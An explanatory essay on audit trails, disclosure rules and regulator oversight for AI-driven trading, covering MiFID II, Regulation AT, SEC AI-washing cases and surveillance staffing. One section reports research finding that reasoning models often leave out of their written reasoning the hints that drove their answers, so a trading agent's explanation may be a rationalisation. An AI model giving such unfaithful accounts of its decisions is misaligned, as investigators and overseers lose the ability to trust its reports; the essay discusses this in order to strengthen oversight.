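A Dutch high-frequency firm trades its own money with a three-part system. A vendor's LLM scores company news, a forecasting model that the firm retrains nightly predicts the price, and a reinforcement-learning program places the orders. One afternoon a company announces that its finance director has resigned.

| Time | What happens | Required record |
|---|---|---|
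| 14:05:00.000 | The announcement reaches the firm | None specified |
| 14:05:01.310 | The LLM scores it 0.9 for bad news and adds "possible accounting problem" | None specified |
| 14:05:01.350 | The forecast falls from €5.00 to €4.80, and a fixed rule decides to sell | Identifier of the deciding algorithm |
| 14:05:01.352 | The third program offers 10,000 shares at €4.99 | Order, time and identifiers |
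| 14:05:01.900 | 6,000 shares trade | Trade, price and identifiers |
| 14:05:02.100 | The program cancels the other 4,000 | Cancellation and time |

From these records, an investigator could reconstruct:

- the state of the order book when the order arrived, using the exchange's data
- the firm, the identifiers and how long the order stood
- how often orders with the same identifiers end in cancellation, and what else the firm was buying or selling at the time
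- the date of the last retraining, if the firm logged it as a material change

The investigator could not reconstruct:

- whether the LLM's score caused the sale or the forecasting model would have sold anyway
- what else was in the LLM's prompt, such as an insider's email
- which version of the LLM the vendor was running that afternoon
- what any part of the system would have done with different news
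- whether other firms' sales depended on the same LLM

MiFID II requires firms to keep records that let a regulator monitor compliance, and a regulator could argue that these include prompts and model versions. An explicit requirement to keep them would be better, because a firm can't recreate a prompt it has deleted.

Storage costs are a weak objection. If each prompt and answer is 25 kilobytes and the system makes 10,000 calls a day, five years of trading produce about 310 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Saving a one-gigabyte forecasting model every night adds about 1.3 terabytes. The vendor's model weights are harder to preserve because only the vendor can store them.

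The log also has to be reliable. In January 2025 the SEC fined two affiliated managers at Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment group, $90 million in total. An employee had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen trading models, which raised some funds' returns by over $400 million and cost others about $165 million. The firm repaid the losses. Its models were real and sophisticated, but it controlled changes to them poorly and had known for years that staff could alter them in this way.

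### What code and explanations reveal

Regulators have traditionally asked for source code because a programmer's rules reveal what a program will do. Code reveals much less about a learned model. Consider a program whose only trading instruction is

order = 1,000 × *w* × (price change in the last minute, in per cent)

where *w* is a weight learned from data and a negative order is a sale. The price has just fallen 2%. If *w* is 1, the program sells 2,000 shares and pushes the price down further. If *w* is −1, it buys 2,000 and supports the price. The code is the same in both cases. A real neural network may have millions of such weights, and an LLM agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its memory and the tools it can call.

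An investigator can use the training data and the reward to explain why a model learned something, but needs to run the model to find out what it does.

ESMA concludes that trading algorithms should be explainable, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how they work. That standard is reasonable if a firm need only describe what the system is for, what data it uses and how it usually behaves, but it is much harder to meet if the firm must give the true reason for a particular order. The AFM expects firms to struggle to give such reasons, and lists weak audit trails and limited transparency from vendors among the coming difficulties.

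An LLM agent's explanation for a trade may be a rationalisation, as in the earlier case of the takeover email. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the prompt presented the answer as information from unauthorised access, the closest case to an insider tip, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models are old and the experiment tested exam questions rather than trades, so the percentages may not carry over to current trading agents. But the results are a good reason to treat an agent's explanation as a lead to check rather than proof of why it traded.

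### Regulation AT and access to source code

The longest American dispute about disclosure concerned source code. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required many firms that trade futures by algorithm to keep their source code, with a history of changes, and to show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request. Officials generally needed a subpoena to see such code at the time. As a compromise, the CFTC proposed in 2016 that its commissioners would have to approve each request made without a subpoena. It withdrew the proposal in 2020.

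Supporters saw code as an ordinary business record. The CFTC already inspected firms' other records without suspecting anyone of an offence, and after a disruption it would need to see quickly what had changed. Opponents, led by J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who later became chairman, replied that a subpoena gives the owner a chance to object before handing over its most valuable property. They also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. That doubt was reasonable, since hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016 and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million.

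The dispute is over whether a regulator should need a reason to suspect a firm before it sees the firm's secrets. MiFID II lets European regulators ask without one. They may request further information "at any time" about a firm's algorithmic trading and the systems it uses, which is broad enough to include code. This seems the better rule for learned models, because even the firm may have no reason to suspect a problem until someone tests the model.

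But regulators don't have to take a model away to inspect it. Stolen weights would save a thief most of the work of training a learned model, which stolen code alone would not. If several rivals obtained the weights, their orders would become more alike. Officials could test the model on the firm's own computers, and the firm could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of every version. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can work back from it to the contents or find a different file that matches. If the firm later produced a model for an investigation, the regulator could check that it was the version that had traded.

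The CFTC may return to the subject, as its chairman, Michael Selig, has indicated that it may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. In October 2026 he promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and invited the industry's views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. A new rule that covered source code but not weights and prompts would reopen the old dispute for little benefit.

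### What firms tell investors

Disclosure to investors is mainly a matter of truthful advertising. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases against investment advisers for false claims about AI, a practice known as AI-washing. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that predicted which companies would succeed, but it had never built that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Negligence is enough to violate one of the anti-fraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act, so an adviser can be liable for carelessly overstating what its AI does. Spoofing requires intent, so a firm whose AI spoofs may escape liability.

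Later cases look more like ordinary fraud, with AI serving mostly as the sales pitch. In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, which had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors while falsely claiming to have an AI-driven trading platform. In December 2025 the agency sued several supposed crypto platforms and investment clubs that had allegedly attracted victims with "AI-generated" tips and taken at least $14 million.

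Legitimate funds raise harder questions. Suppose a fund advertises that "AI selects our shares", but an LLM ranks 500 companies and a manager picks 30 from the top 100. The claim is false, although "AI helps to select our shares" would be true. It may be more dangerous for a fund to claim that people make all its decisions when a fixed rule automatically trades on a model's forecast, because investors would believe in a human check that doesn't exist. A useful description would therefore specify which decisions the model makes and who can stop it, without depending on a definition of AI.

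The SEC's predictive data analytics proposal of July 2023 went beyond disclosure. If a broker or adviser used technology to deal with investors and the technology put the firm's interests ahead of theirs, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. The proposal covered discretionary trading in clients' accounts, but not a firm's trading with its own money.

Suppose a brokerage app's model learns which alerts make each customer trade, and the broker earns 50 cents a trade. The broker can disclose that it profits when customers trade more. But a customer who gets 40 alerts a month can't tell which ones the model chose to make her trade more, and the model keeps adapting to her responses. The SEC therefore argued that disclosure was not enough. Opponents, including two of its five commissioners, objected that this abandoned the traditional approach of informing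 investors and letting them choose. Firms also complained that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and that brokers and advisers already had duties to act in their clients' interest.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The critics were right about its scope, since a rule that treats spreadsheets and self-learning sales systems alike will mostly produce paperwork. But their answer to the app example, where a truthful warning changes almost nothing, was weaker. A narrower rule could have covered only models that learn from individual customers' responses and whose reward includes the firm's revenue.

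### Figures for the public

The public has little information about AI trading beyond occasional surveys, which rely on what firms choose to report. Trading records could provide better figures without revealing anyone's strategy. Regulators in the EU and the UK already receive algorithm identifiers, so they would only need firms to mark which ones belong to learned models. Reporting has made similar figures possible in China, where the CSRC announced in July 2024 that the country had just over 1,600 high-frequency trading accounts, more than 20% fewer than at the start of the year.

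The CFTC's weekly *Commitments of Traders* report is a good example of how to disclose market data while protecting traders' secrets. It gives the combined futures positions of different types of trader, with a three-day delay, and only for markets with at least 20 large traders. A similar report could give the share of trading that depends on each of the main LLMs.

Such figures would help outsiders judge the risk of a monoculture, but they could also help manipulators. If the figures showed that 60% of news-based trading in small companies' shares depended on one particular LLM, someone planning to post a forged takeover bid would know which model to test it on first. Delaying publication would not help much, since firms don't change their models every week. It might be safer to publish how concentrated the market is and give the names of the models only to regulators.

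### Whether regulators can use the data

More disclosure helps only if someone can examine it. The FCA uses transaction reports extensively every day, including to look for market abuse. *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves* (2026) reports that the CFTC had 708 full-time employees at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and about 543 in April 2026, a fall of 23%, while its responsibilities were growing. Selig told Congress that AI and automation were making up for the lost staff. These include agent-based tools for market surveillance, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026).

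Other regulators are also turning to AI. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use it to monitor exposures and communication. The FCA is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while leaving difficult judgements to specialists, according to *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (EconoTimes, 2026). Lim and colleagues see clear advantages in using AI to check data, combine sources and detect unusual trading, but note that adoption depends heavily on an authority's resources.

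Detecting unusual trading is easier than finding abuse. Suppose a surveillance model checks a million order patterns a day, of which 100 are abusive. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts are correct. At 20 minutes per alert, one person would need about 45 working days to review one day's alerts. An AI agent could do the first review, and richer logs would help it dismiss false alerts, for example by showing that a market maker cancelled an order because of a profit warning.

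The regulator would then depend on its own agent's judgement. The AFM warns that firms' AI-generated compliance reports may be flawed. If one LLM writes such a report and the regulator's LLM summarises it, an error could influence a decision without anyone looking at the underlying orders. Regulators could guard against this by having people check a random sample of cases using the raw records, including some that the AI dismissed. They would also need to log their own models' versions, prompts and outputs, since a firm accused because of an AI alert will want to know how the regulator produced it.
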